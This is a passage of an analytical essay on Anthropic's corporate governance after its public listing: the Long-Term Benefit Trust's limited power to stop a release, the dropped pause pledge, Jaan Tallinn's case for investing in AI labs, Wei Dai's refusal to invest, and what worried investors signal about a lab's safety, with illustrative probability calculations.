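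Press accounts disagree about how many directors the trust controls. The Straits Times and The Tech Portal say four of the seven. A more precise Associated Press report, carried by Boston 25 News, says the trust elects three directors outright and the shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

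Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has that power, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She can therefore help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. OpenAI's equivalent can halt a release, but Anthropic's is not known to have that power.

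### Who could stop a dangerous release

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would bring in billions of dollars a month, and its safety researchers find signs that people may not be able to control it.

Dario Amodei could decide not to release the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and no trustee or investor is known to have forced the decision. If he wants to release it, the researchers can try to persuade the other founders, any four of whom could threaten to vote him off the board. That would take time and change at most three of the seven directors.

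The board could order him to wait, provided that somebody put the question on its agenda. A motion to stop the release needs four votes. If the three directors whom the founders elect support Amodei, all four of the others have to oppose him. Suppose each of those four is 90% likely to do so, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them do is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

If each is 70% likely, the chance falls to 24%. Slow appointments also help whoever wants to go ahead with a release. With only three trust directors in office, as may have been the case after Kreps left, they could at best tie with three supporters of the release, and a tie would not stop it.

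The trustees can't vote on the release themselves. If they think their directors are making a mistake, they can replace the three they elect outright, but that leaves them one vote short of a majority. Removing the seventh director, who might be the only obstacle, would require the consent of a committee on which Daniela Amodei sits. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

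The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in December 2023 that even with its full powers, the trust could not remove him, the president or any other employee. The board chooses the chief executive, so four determined directors might be able to dismiss him. But Gioino reports that some decisions need a supermajority of the board. If dismissing him is one of them, the trust's directors would need the vote of a director whom the founders elected. After being dismissed, he would still be a director unless the founders voted him out, and the staff might follow him to another company, as OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Sam Altman in 2023.

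Even together, public shareholders could not stop the release, because they hold less than half of the general vote and don't elect the trust's directors. A lawsuit is also unlikely to help. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that puts profit ahead of safety. He said that being a public benefit corporation gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

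Anthropic could afford to hold back one model. At the end of September, before the listing, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, with $69.8 billion due on purchases and leases over the following year. But its commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it needs years of fast growth to pay for them. Directors who proposed a long pause would have to explain where that money would come from.

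The trust is still worth having in this example. A chief executive who knows that four of his seven directors aren't beholden to investors will probably prepare a better case for releasing a model, and will find it easier to resist investors who want an earlier release. But the structure is far more reliable at keeping shareholders from overriding the founders than at protecting the public when the founders judge badly.

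Anthropic has described the trust differently to different audiences. After OpenAI's crisis, investors and customers asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. The company tells the public that the trust is a check on how it develops AI. Both can be true if the trust works slowly, through appointments. But a trust that could overrule management in a crisis could also cause roughly the kind of upheaval that Israel ruled out. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat of OpenAI's crisis at Anthropic.

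### The promise to pause

For its first two and a half years, the trust also had a written rule to hold Anthropic to. In September 2023 the company published a responsible scaling policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models and committed the company to pause if those safeguards were not ready. An employee had to report to the board and the trust every quarter on whether Anthropic was following the policy.

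In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whether or not its competitors did. It reasoned that if a careful laboratory stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. This argument has some merit, and Anthropic would have been foolish to keep a promise it had come to think would make the world more dangerous. But its competitors were already racing when it made the commitment in 2023. A commitment to stop is useful mainly because it binds a company when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one a few months before it asked the public for money.

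The change made the trustees' job harder, because a trustee who can point to a broken rule has a much stronger case for replacing a director than one who only thinks the company is moving too fast. No trustee is known to have objected publicly.

On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the statement's organisers also cite the February decision. About 80 prominent researchers, executives and academics signed at the start, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn. The organisers counted more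 than 1,000 names by 24 November.

The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the signers disagree with one another. Some are safety researchers who believe Anthropic's warnings and want it to act on them. Others want AI to develop faster. Both groups can object to a company whose actions contradict its statements, while disagreeing completely about which of the two it should change. The accusation is mostly fair as a description, since Anthropic's prospectus presents recursive self-improvement as central to its business. The statement can't settle whether that is reckless, because the answer depends on whether someone worse would otherwise achieve it first.

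Anthropic had not replied to The National by publication, but Amodei addressed the general complaint in his speech before trading began. He said the company talks about the risks because it thinks they are avoidable, and that avoiding them depends on the choices of the people building AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his message after the debut, in which he promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

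Taken literally, this goes further than the policy Anthropic abandoned in February, because it makes no exception for what competitors do. But it doesn't specify what test a model has to pass or who decides whether it has passed. After a conversation with Amodei, Moskovitz believed in a promise about the frontier that employees later said was never a commitment. The trust's directors could ask for Amodei's new promise in writing, with thresholds, while the statement is recent and Anthropic has more cash than ever.

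## The argument for investing in a company one thinks dangerous

Tallinn says people often ask him why he invests in AI if it worries him so much. The answers he gave between 2023 and 2026 add up to an argument with five premises:

1. The company would raise the money anyway.
2. The investors it would otherwise turn to would care less about the risk.
3. A stake buys a voice in what the company does.
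4. If the company succeeds, the investor can spend the profits on making AI safer.
5. These gains outweigh the harm that the investment does.

Tallinn has never listed his reasons for investing in AI companies, and his emphasis has changed. In April 2023 he told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". The same month, in *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had invested in AI research companies for influence, not profit. When he defended himself on an online forum in 2025, he described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, and did not give influence as a reason.

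### Whether someone else would have paid

Counterfactual funding is the money a company would have raised if a given investor had declined. For Anthropic today, it is practically the same as actual funding, so a worried investor who stayed away made practically no difference to how much the company raised. Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had first proposed, and they still rose 17% on the first day.

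DeepMind was in the opposite position in 2010, and without Founders Fund it might never have got started. Tallinn's investment, which came later and bought about 1% of the company, mattered much less.

Anthropic's first round, in 2021, is harder to judge. According to Ärileht's *Amazon teeb megainvesteeringu ettevõttesse, mille varajane investor on Jaan Tallinn* (2023), an Estonian business report, Tallinn said that venture capitalists were lining up to invest and that he worked hard to persuade the founders not to take their money. In Newcomer's account, venture firms passed on the company for years, which suggests less interest than Tallinn described. His defence also depends on that interest having been strong, which is a reason to discount his memory of it a little.

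The queue may have been as long as he remembers, but he also believes that the founders did not want investors who would push for profit early on. If every worried investor had declined, the founders might have taken the venture capital anyway, raised a smaller sum, or spent six months looking for friendlier backers. Such a delay would have been a real effect of declining to invest, which people overlook when they ask only whether the company would have existed.

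### Whose money it displaced

According to Ärileht, Tallinn objects to venture capitalists because they have to make money for their own investors, so they cannot stop halfway if the work starts to look dangerous. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he pitches himself to founders as a different kind of investor, one who uses his own money, has no boss, and can give up profits if that would do some good.

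He seems to have been unusually patient. In 2022 he told Ärileht that Anthropic did not need to be profitable, because its main work was alignment research. NDTV Profit, citing CNBC, reports that he did not expect it to become profitable. Anthropic also kept its first chatbot off the market for months, which an ordinary venture fund might have resisted.

Money from patient investors soon became a small part of what Anthropic raised. Within two years of its first round, the company had taken money from Google and a venture firm, and Amazon followed. Early investors cannot choose later ones unless a written agreement gives them that right. An investor willing to give up profits can stop a company only if he also has enough votes.

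The money Tallinn displaced did not leave the industry. A venture fund that Anthropic turned away still had to invest its cash somewhere, and may have put it into a less careful AI company. Displacing other investors can therefore improve the ownership of one company while increasing the total money available to build AI.

### "Plan A failed"

Tallinn wanted to own enough of each AI company to have a voice in it, but not so much that he sped it up. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had always found this a dilemma. His shares did give him access. After he invested in DeepMind, other AI companies were easier to approach, and by April 2023 he was an observer on Anthropic's board.

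That same month, after the labs he had funded declined to sign the pause letter, he concluded that "Plan A failed". He meant that the companies were moving so fast that even a conscientious one could no longer keep the technology under control, not that Anthropic had turned out to be careless. He now wanted governments to limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a model.

A pause was a severe test of an investor's influence because, as Tallinn explained in 2026 on Hsu's podcast, Manifold, a lab that slows down alone drops out of the race while the race continues. No small shareholder can change that. An investor who fails to win a pause might still persuade a company to test a model for another month, and outsiders would never hear about it. But Tallinn has not publicly named a decision at Anthropic that he changed. He welcomed the company's decision to hold back Mythos but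 claimed no direct part in it.

The hope of influencing a company by investing in it is also in tension with the claim that the money is replaceable. A founder with a dozen offers has little reason to listen to any one investor. Investors have the most leverage when the founder has no other offers, which is also when their money does the most to speed the company up. Tallinn got around this through personal relationships. Founders who liked and trusted him would take his advice even when they could easily have replaced his money, but they might also have taken it if he hadn't invested.

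### Spending the proceeds

On the forum, Tallinn said of the profits that the amount he gives away rises and falls with his wealth, and that his giving is needed most if AI progresses quickly. AI shares are therefore a kind of insurance. They will pay out if AI progresses quickly, and although they will be worth little if it stalls, there will then be less need for safety research.

Tallinn's Anthropic shares could fund the whole field of AI safety at its present size for about fifteen years, if the following estimates are about right. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* (2026) cites Forbes' estimate that he owns 1.15% of the company, worth $15.6 billion at the listing price, or about 260 times what he paid. On Manifold he agreed that the world spends at most about $1 billion a year on AI safety, against roughly $1 trillion on building AI.

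CzechCrunch estimates that Tallinn has so far given about $150 million for AI safety, biological threats and other existential risks, or about 1% of the estimated value of the shares. The true figure may be higher. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the main public channel for his giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn has said that about half of his philanthropy is not on that fund's list. If that was true in both years, he gave about $114 million in those two years alone. He also said that he had trouble turning his start-up shares into cash, so little of this money can have come from Anthropic.

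Moskovitz and Tuna have given far more, mostly to other causes. Forbes India counted more than $4 billion by November 2025, including over $600 million in the latest fiscal year, with the largest share going to global health. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* puts their total above $5 billion. Coefficient Giving has directed $7 billion, most of it from them, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). By June 2023, Open Philanthropy had made more than 170 AI grants worth over $300 million, according to News 24's *Dustin Moskovitz d’Asana est optimiste sur l’IA mais préoccupé par les risques*. That presumably includes the $30 million for OpenAI.

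Moskovitz made most of his fortune at Facebook and would have had plenty to give away without Anthropic. In November 2025, Forbes India put the couple's stake at $500 million, and they had about another $21 billion in personal wealth and their foundation. They were already struggling to give money away faster than it grew. The stake must be worth several times more since the listing, but Moskovitz had much less reason than Tallinn to invest for the proceeds.

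Timing is the biggest problem with the insurance. Tallinn admitted on the forum that his policy "does not work too well" if very powerful AI arrives soon, because he cannot sell shares in a private company quickly. On Manifold he guessed that such AI was probably years away, not decades. Anthropic has since gone public, but CzechCrunch reports that he is under a lock-up, which bars earlier shareholders from selling for several months.

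Many other donors will also have money to give when Tallinn can sell his shares. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees will be able to donate large sums from next spring. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". If Anthropic's success makes many people who worry about AI rich at once, each extra dollar for safety research will do less than Tallinn might have expected in 2021.

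Tallinn's money could still be worth more than that of Anthropic's founders for some purposes. For years he has supported campaigns to stop companies like Anthropic from training larger models, which the founders are unlikely to fund.

### What the investment can damage

Tallinn himself named the main harm, which is that another competitor might speed everyone up. He told Semafor that it was great to have a lab focused on safety but that "this is proliferation". On Manifold he said that new labs had ended Hassabis's plan to build a comfortable lead and then use it to work on safety, because people and ideas moved between the labs and kept any one of them from getting far ahead. OpenAI had damaged the plan well before 2021, so Anthropic's investors bear only part of the blame.

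Some people concerned about AI think critics exaggerate the harm of speeding up its development. One forum commenter argued that slowing AI down slightly matters far less than having people who fear it do the research, because if they all refuse, only people who don't fear it will be left. Anyone who accepts this argument can think it good to fund a careful lab without claiming that other investors would have supplied the money anyway. Tallinn doesn't go that far, since he has doubted whether anyone should build these systems.

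An investment can also serve as an endorsement. Another commenter claimed that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people known for their concern about safety seemed to approve of it, and that much of the company's value depends on that approval. Tallinn thinks it plausible but unclear that his name helped with recruiting. His remarks on Manifold support the commenter's claim more than he acknowledged. He said that lab leaders who dismiss the danger find it harder to hire talented people, and he cited the billions that Zuckerberg had paid for AI researchers as some evidence. If a reputation for concern is worth that much, an investment from a prominent person worried about AI may be worth more to a lab as an endorsement than as cash.

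Owning shares can also change what the owner says. The host of The Cognitive Revolution asked Tallinn about a report that Anthropic expected that companies that fell behind in 2025 or 2026 would never catch up. Tallinn replied that he couldn't comment because he was an investor and a board observer, but added that the report, if accurate, was strong evidence of a race "that is going to get us killed". His stake evidently hadn't stopped him from warning about the race, but listeners didn't learn what one of the few outsiders with access to the board knew about Anthropic's plans.

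The less visible danger is that an investor stops noticing problems. Speaking on Manifold about people who dismiss the risks of AI, Tallinn quoted Upton Sinclair's remark about how hard it is to explain something to a person whose job depends on not understanding it. The remark applies at least as well to someone with most of his fortune in one AI company, though Tallinn's continued support for restrictions suggests that he has resisted the temptation better than most people would.

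### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose 1998 proposal for electronic money anticipated Bitcoin, has discussed the dangers of AI online for many years. He turned down the chance to invest in the Anthropic funding round that Tallinn led. He says Anthropic invited a number of people from the communities around Yudkowsky and effective altruism to invest, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement.

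Dai did not want to suggest that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that he trusted Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. He had formed his view of Dario Amodei from a private document called "The Big Blob of Compute", in which Amodei argued that AI improves mainly with more computing power and data. Dai also wanted no part in work that he thought increased existential risk, and he feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said in Anthropic's favour.

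The terms of the invitation didn't fit a kinder explanation Dai considered, that Anthropic wanted people like him to hold it to account. As he remembers them, small investors would have pooled their money in a special purpose vehicle, a company that appears as a single shareholder. Its manager, who was not known for worrying about AI, would have cast all the votes, leaving investors like Dai with no formal say. Anthropic told him that start-ups commonly do this, and Dai accepts that. But a manager can also let each investor direct a share of the votes, and Anthropic did not offer that option.

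If Dai had not refused to invest, every $100,000 he put in would have been worth about $26 million at the listing price, assuming the average return Forbes estimates for Tallinn. When a reader asked for proof that the risk was his real reason, he pointed to a comment from 2023, before most of the rise in Anthropic's value. He said he had kept quiet until then because it seemed rude to discuss views he knew from a private document.

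Another reader told him that he could have bought the shares and said publicly that he disapproved of the company. Anthropic raised its $124 million without him, which supports the view that his money didn't matter. But when an investor calls a company dangerous and then buys part of it, most people would probably judge his opinion by the purchase rather than the disclaimer. Tallinn had worried about this too, and discussed it with Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares around the time he invested.

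### Choosing for everyone in the same position

Suppose a founder approaches ten worried investors. Each reasons that if he declines, the other nine and a few venture capitalists will make up the difference, so declining would achieve nothing. Each is right, and all ten invest. If all ten had declined, the founder might have raised half as much. Whether refusing appears to matter therefore depends on whether an investor considers only his own refusal or that of everyone in his position.

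Tallinn conceded on the forum that people who think in the second way have a fair criticism of him, citing Dai's refusal as an example. He noted that his policy tends to match those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, so an argument for changing it might apply to theirs too.

Dai has done influential work on this way of thinking, but he declined to use it in his own defence. He said he had relied mostly on common-sense ethics and ordinary reasoning about what other people would do. In his view, the group whose decisions are correlated with one's own is tiny, perhaps only exact copies of oneself, because people differ in their attitudes to risk and money, their ethics and their trust in others. Tallinn thought it plausible that he and Dai belonged to the same group. But Anthropic had invited both to invest and they made opposite choices, which is decent evidence for Dai's view.

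The worried investors could have coordinated by talking to one another, whether or not they reasoned alike. Few people took part in the first round, and several of them had friends in common. They could have all agreed not to invest, or to invest only in return for a written veto over dangerous releases. One of Tallinn's critics on the forum thinks they should have refused, but admits that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders and left the investors with neither influence nor profits.

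An illustrative calculation shows why acting together can change the answer. Suppose that each million dollars of investment produces 20 units of good through the investor's voice and the proceeds, and 5 units of harm through endorsement and conflicts of interest. If the company could not have found that million elsewhere, speeding it up does another 100 units of harm. With *r* as the chance that someone else would have supplied the money, the expected result is

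20 − 5 − 100 × (1 − *r*)

| Chance of replacement | Expected harm from speeding up | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | +10 |
| 85% | 15 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | −35 |

The 95% might describe one investor acting alone, and the 50% all of them acting together. Each investor could then correctly conclude that investing does good, even though the group does harm. The good result at 95% also disappears if the harm from endorsement and conflicts is 15 units instead of 5, or if AI arrives before the investor can spend the proceeds and the 20 units of good fall to 10.

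All of these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. When a critic asked whether the safety work that Tallinn's money supported had made up for the extra competition, he agreed that this was an open question, but said that a world in which he had declined to invest does not look obviously better to him. This is weaker than what the argument is supposed to show, which is that investing made the world safer.

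### What investors have done about the conflict

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that this would put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The move addresses the simplest suspicion, that the couple might treat Anthropic leniently for personal gain.

Their philanthropy still has a conflict, because the more Anthropic is worth, the more the vehicle can give away. A donor can sincerely want the company to do well for the sake of the charities that will benefit. Personal ties such as Karnofsky's also remain. One newcomer to the field wrote on the forum that a few people had complained of being afraid to campaign for AI safety laws, because this might hurt Anthropic and so displease Open Philanthropy. This is hearsay, and the couple's money has also paid for a good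 deal of work on regulating AI companies, but a funder this large can make people cautious even if it doesn't ask them to be.

Disclosure helps readers take such ties into account. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) examines how Anthropic's new wealth might flow to charities linked to effective altruism. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder, so Moskovitz's money supports some of the journalism about the company he invested in.

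An Anthropic employee has described a stricter method. Before joining in 2021, he began writing down events that would make him quit, such as a severe or wilful breach of the company's safety policy. He also resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. An investor could do the same by publishing, before buying, what would make him sell or speak out. One of Tallinn's critics similarly asked him to publish his concerns about a company before he invests. Tallinn did not take up the idea in his reply.

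By late November 2026 he had not announced what he would do with his Anthropic fortune. The lock-up stops him from selling for now, but he could already promise how much he will give away and by when.

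## What such ties tell an outsider about a lab

People deciding whether to work for an AI company, or how strictly to regulate it, usually can't read its board papers, but they may know that a prominent person who worries about AI owns part of it. Commentators have interpreted such ties in at least four ways, and they disagree even about whether the ties are a good sign.

### Reassurance

In January 2014, when news broke that Google was buying DeepMind, users of an online forum asked whether anyone had warned Google about accidentally killing everybody. In the discussion, *Google may be trying to take over the world* (2014), one commenter answered that Shane Legg knew about the risks, as did Tallinn, a top donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and that the two would probably talk to Google about their fears. Another commenter had read about the planned ethics board and called it a relief.

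The discussion began on 27 January. Tallinn and Legg had resigned as directors three days earlier, along with the rest of the board, so the first commenter was partly reassured by a board position that no longer existed. Legg still worked at DeepMind and could raise his fears with his new employer. Tallinn was now outside the company, though he had friends there.

Others were more doubtful. One suspected that the ethics board would handle everyday matters, such as stopping Google from skewing medical search results towards drug companies that paid it. Another guessed that only someone very senior could steer Google. A third knew that an Oxford institute had discussed safety standards with DeepMind, but had not spoken to the ethics board and admitted not knowing how serious the board was. This third view was the most sensible, because Legg and Tallinn's real understanding of the danger did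 not show what either could make Google do.

### Help with hiring

Tallinn has suggested a less flattering reading, that investors like him may have helped Anthropic recruit. He said on Hsu's podcast that the head of a lab might acknowledge existential risk because they believe in it. They might also do so because clever staff know AI could get out of hand and see a leader who admits this as more legitimate. This gives outsiders reason to be a little unsure why leaders talk about the risk, though Tallinn is pretty sure that many of them mean it.

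The same doubt applies to a founder's choice of investor. A founder would welcome Tallinn's money whether they fear AGI themselves or only want to hire people who do.

Worried people seem to gather at Anthropic. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic employees made up 47% of the signatories, although Google and Meta are far bigger companies. But this doesn't show that Tallinn's investment attracted any of them, and signing is easier for people whose chief executive talks about the same dangers. Nearly a quarter of all signatories stayed anonymous, so some evidently thought signing was risky.

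A lab's workforce can also include people with very different hopes. Hsu asked Tallinn about rumours that some people at the core of the big labs look forward to AI replacing humanity. Tallinn guessed that 10% or 15% might think that way.

A company may stop advertising a tie once it becomes awkward. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told a magazine that she was no expert on effective altruism and that it was "a bit of an outdated term". She is married to Karnofsky, and three of the movement's largest funders invested early in Anthropic. An Anthropic employee who identifies with the movement thought the published quotations gave a misleading picture, but added that the company should be less evasive about its connections.

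### A safety label on a faster race

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at an AI safety training camp, argued in a 2025 essay that Anthropic's founders had in effect acted as "moderate accelerationists". In his account, Dario Amodei and his colleagues sped up AI at OpenAI by building the language models GPT-2 and then GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. They then sped it up again by starting a competitor, and both times they said it would make AI safer.

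Ellen thinks worried backers keep making the same mistake. Founders talk about the danger, which helps them hire worried engineers and raise their first money. The company then comes to depend on a technology giant for computing power and later funding. Its early supporters lose faith and back the next founders who promise to be different. Ellen counts DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

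Ellen's account of who paid for these companies and whom they came to depend on is hard to fault, but his claim about speed is shakier. He argues that Google held back from building such large language models until ChatGPT frightened it, and guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Nobody can test what would have happened without OpenAI, and Ellen acknowledges that his essay is not a balanced analysis.

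The Anthropic employee who had written down what would make him quit replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong, and that if they were right he would have left and spoken out years ago. He added that his views rested partly on information that isn't public. His staying is mild evidence in Anthropic's favour, but outsiders have seen only some of the conditions on his list. After Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, another user asked him what would count as breaching the policy if rewriting it did not.

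### Critics who may need the money

The fourth reading concerns the people who are supposed to watch the labs. Woo reported in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that philanthropies were talking to potential donors and preparing for money from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving has set up funds, including one for AI safety, that other donors can join, and its website invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Newly rich AI researchers are obvious candidates to join. A watchdog group that hopes for grants from them has a reason to be tactful about their employer, even if nobody asks it to be.

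One forum commenter thought that once a policymaker learns that a movement's allies hold a fortune in one AI company, the movement has to show that its proposals don't favour that company, which is hard to do in a technical field. Anthropic's competitors would also have good reason to keep bringing up these holdings.

The capture is far from complete, since some of Anthropic's fiercest critics belong to the same movement and Tallinn pays for campaigns to restrain companies like it. But it does make an absence of complaints less reassuring to an outsider, because safety groups may be less willing to criticize Anthropic than to criticize a company with no ties to their donors.

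### How far one fact should move an opinion

A signal is an observable fact that should change an outsider's estimate of something unseen, in this case how a lab handles risk. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A careful lab here is one that would hold back a profitable model if it couldn't show that the model was safe. The prior odds are the outsider's odds that the lab is careful before learning the fact, and the posterior odds are the odds after learning it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the fact at a careful lab divided by the probability of seeing it at a careless one. The percentages in both illustrations are invented.

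Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. Suppose also that 80% of careful labs and 20% of careless labs have a worried investor. If the outsider learns that this lab has one, the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, so the odds that the lab is careful become 4 to 1 and the outsider's estimate rises from 50% to 80%.

The second illustration uses a weak tie. The outsider again starts at even odds that the lab is careful, but 60% of careful labs and 40% of careless labs have such an investor. The ratio is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, so the odds become 3 to 2, and the estimated chance that the lab is careful rises only from 50% to 60%.

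People who ask whether a careful lab would have an investor like Tallinn can easily forget to ask whether a careless lab would have one too.

Such ties seem to be weak evidence about a lab's safety governance. DeepMind, Vicarious, OpenAI and Anthropic all had a worried backer, so having one doesn't distinguish them from each other. Tallinn invested to gain influence, and an investor with that aim has at least as much reason to choose a careless lab as a careful one. Outsiders also hear much more often about the people who invested than about those who, like Wei Dai, declined.

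The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. An outsider who thinks only one lab in five is careful begins at odds of 1 to 4, and even the informative tie in the first illustration raises the probability that the lab is careful to only 50%.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers show good intentions, lists ways such signals can fail, including that a developer may be able to send one without doing what it stands for. A worried investor's name has this weakness, because accepting Tallinn's money commits a founder to very little.

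Different audiences also draw different conclusions. A commentary from Fudan University describes Amodei arguing that AI companies need stronger checks on their leaders than other private firms usually have, and pointing to Anthropic's trust. A member of the public may take this to mean that somebody can stop the company, while an investor may take it to mean that a scandal is unlikely.

According to the paper, a signal's meaning can also change as people respond to incentives. If having a worried investor helps a lab recruit staff, careless labs will look for one too. The percentages of careful and careless labs with such an investor then move closer together, and the first illustration comes to resemble the second.

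### Several names from one circle

Anthropic's early history includes several reassuring names. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested, Luke Muehlhauser joined the board and Paul Christiano became a trustee. An outsider who treated these as four independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would multiply them to get odds of 256 to 1 and conclude that Anthropic was 99.6% likely to be careful.

That would be a serious mistake, because these people knew and influenced one another. Tallinn proposed Muehlhauser, who worked for an organisation that Moskovitz funded and Karnofsky helped run. Christiano had shared a house with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei. According to Ellen's essay, Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest.

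How much a second tie adds depends on how much more likely it is at a careful lab than at a careless one, given the first tie. Suppose that once Tallinn has invested, Moskovitz follows him into 90% of careful labs and 75% of careless ones. The second investment is then only 1.2 times as likely at a careful lab. Together the two investments give odds of 4.8 to 1 that the lab is careful, or 83%, whereas two independent signals would give 16 to 1, or 94%.

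Friends' opinions are still worth something, since a former housemate may know more about Amodei's character than any investor could learn from a company's accounts. But if one member of a circle misjudges him, the others are likely to as well. A favorable report from a safety auditor who knew none of them would add more than a fifth endorsement from the circle.

### What a right costs

Helen Toner's paper, which caused trouble between her and Altman, was about how to tell serious commitments from empty ones. CSET, the Georgetown centre where she worked, published the paper, which describes a costly signal as one whose sender would suffer political, reputational or financial harm by backing down.

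The paper distinguishes four ways to create that cost. A company can tie its hands with a public promise, as Anthropic did when it committed to pause. It can sink money into something at the start, such as testing facilities. It can take on costs in instalments, such as repeated inspections. Or it can accept a cost now that its later actions may reduce, such as the expense of building models that people can interpret. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise in February 2026 shows that a company may be willing to accept the embarrassment of going back on its word.

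Founders can give up more by granting a right over the company, because it limits what they can do and may put off ordinary investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, complain that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people who want profit, then let self-appointed individuals decide how much of it to sacrifice. They treat this as a built-in conflict, and for shareholders it is one. That conflict also makes the arrangement informative, because a founder who cared only about growth would have little reason to accept it.

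Some more invented numbers show the difference. If 90% of careful labs and 80% of careless ones would take a worried investor's money, learning that a lab took it raises a 50% estimate that the lab is careful to just 53%. If 40% of careful labs and 5% of careless ones would give an outsider a veto over dangerous releases, finding such a veto raises the same 50% estimate to 89%. Finding no veto lowers it from 50% to only 39%, since most labs of either kind wouldn't have granted one.

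So an outsider shouldn't judge a lab too harshly for lacking a guardian. Gioino notes that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati set one up at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. Both had complained about Altman and seen what happened when OpenAI's board tried to remove him, so they may have concluded that guardians don't work.

It also matters who wanted the right. Jesse Fried told Gioino that, apart from the original nonprofit, OpenAI never really chose its structure, whereas Anthropic could have had any structure and chose the trust. The trust is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's founders than the OpenAI Foundation's vetoes are about Altman, since OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general. Those vetoes may still protect the public better, because a restraint can work well even if it was forced on a company.

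Anthropic's founders also kept 50.1% of the general vote for themselves, so the trust cost them less than it first appears.

### The cases side by side

The last two rows are included for comparison, because they show rights that belong to an office rather than to an investor.

| Holder and company | Instrument held | Who chose the holder | How long it lasted | Documented use | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
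| Nosek, DeepMind | Director; his fund held 27–39% | Founders Fund | 2 years 11 months | None on safety | Sale to Google |
| Tallinn, DeepMind | Director; about 1% | The founders or later investors | 2 years 1 month | None on safety | Sale to Google |
| Moskovitz, Vicarious | Director | Good Ventures, as lead investor | From 2012; end date unclear | None on safety | Alphabet's Intrinsic bought the company |
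| Musk, OpenAI | Co-chair with one vote; donations | He was a founder | 2 years 2 months | Stopped donating in a dispute over control | Resigned |
| Karnofsky, OpenAI | Director, through a grant | Open Philanthropy | About 4½ years | No known decision changed | Resigned over a family conflict of interest |
| Toner, OpenAI | Director; no equity | Karnofsky invited her | 2 years 2 months | Voted to dismiss Altman | Left in the deal that brought him back |
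| Muehlhauser, Anthropic | Director | Tallinn proposed him | About 3 years | None known | Stepped down |
| Tallinn and Moskovitz, Anthropic | Shares (Moskovitz moved his to a nonprofit vehicle in 2025); board observers | Themselves | Since 2021 | None known | Continues, much diluted |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic | Names a majority of the board: elects three of seven directors and nominates a fourth | Anthropic's board, then the trustees | Since 2023 | Chose directors, often late | Continues |
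| Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI | Can halt a release | OpenAI's board | Since 2024 | Asked for two delays | Continues |

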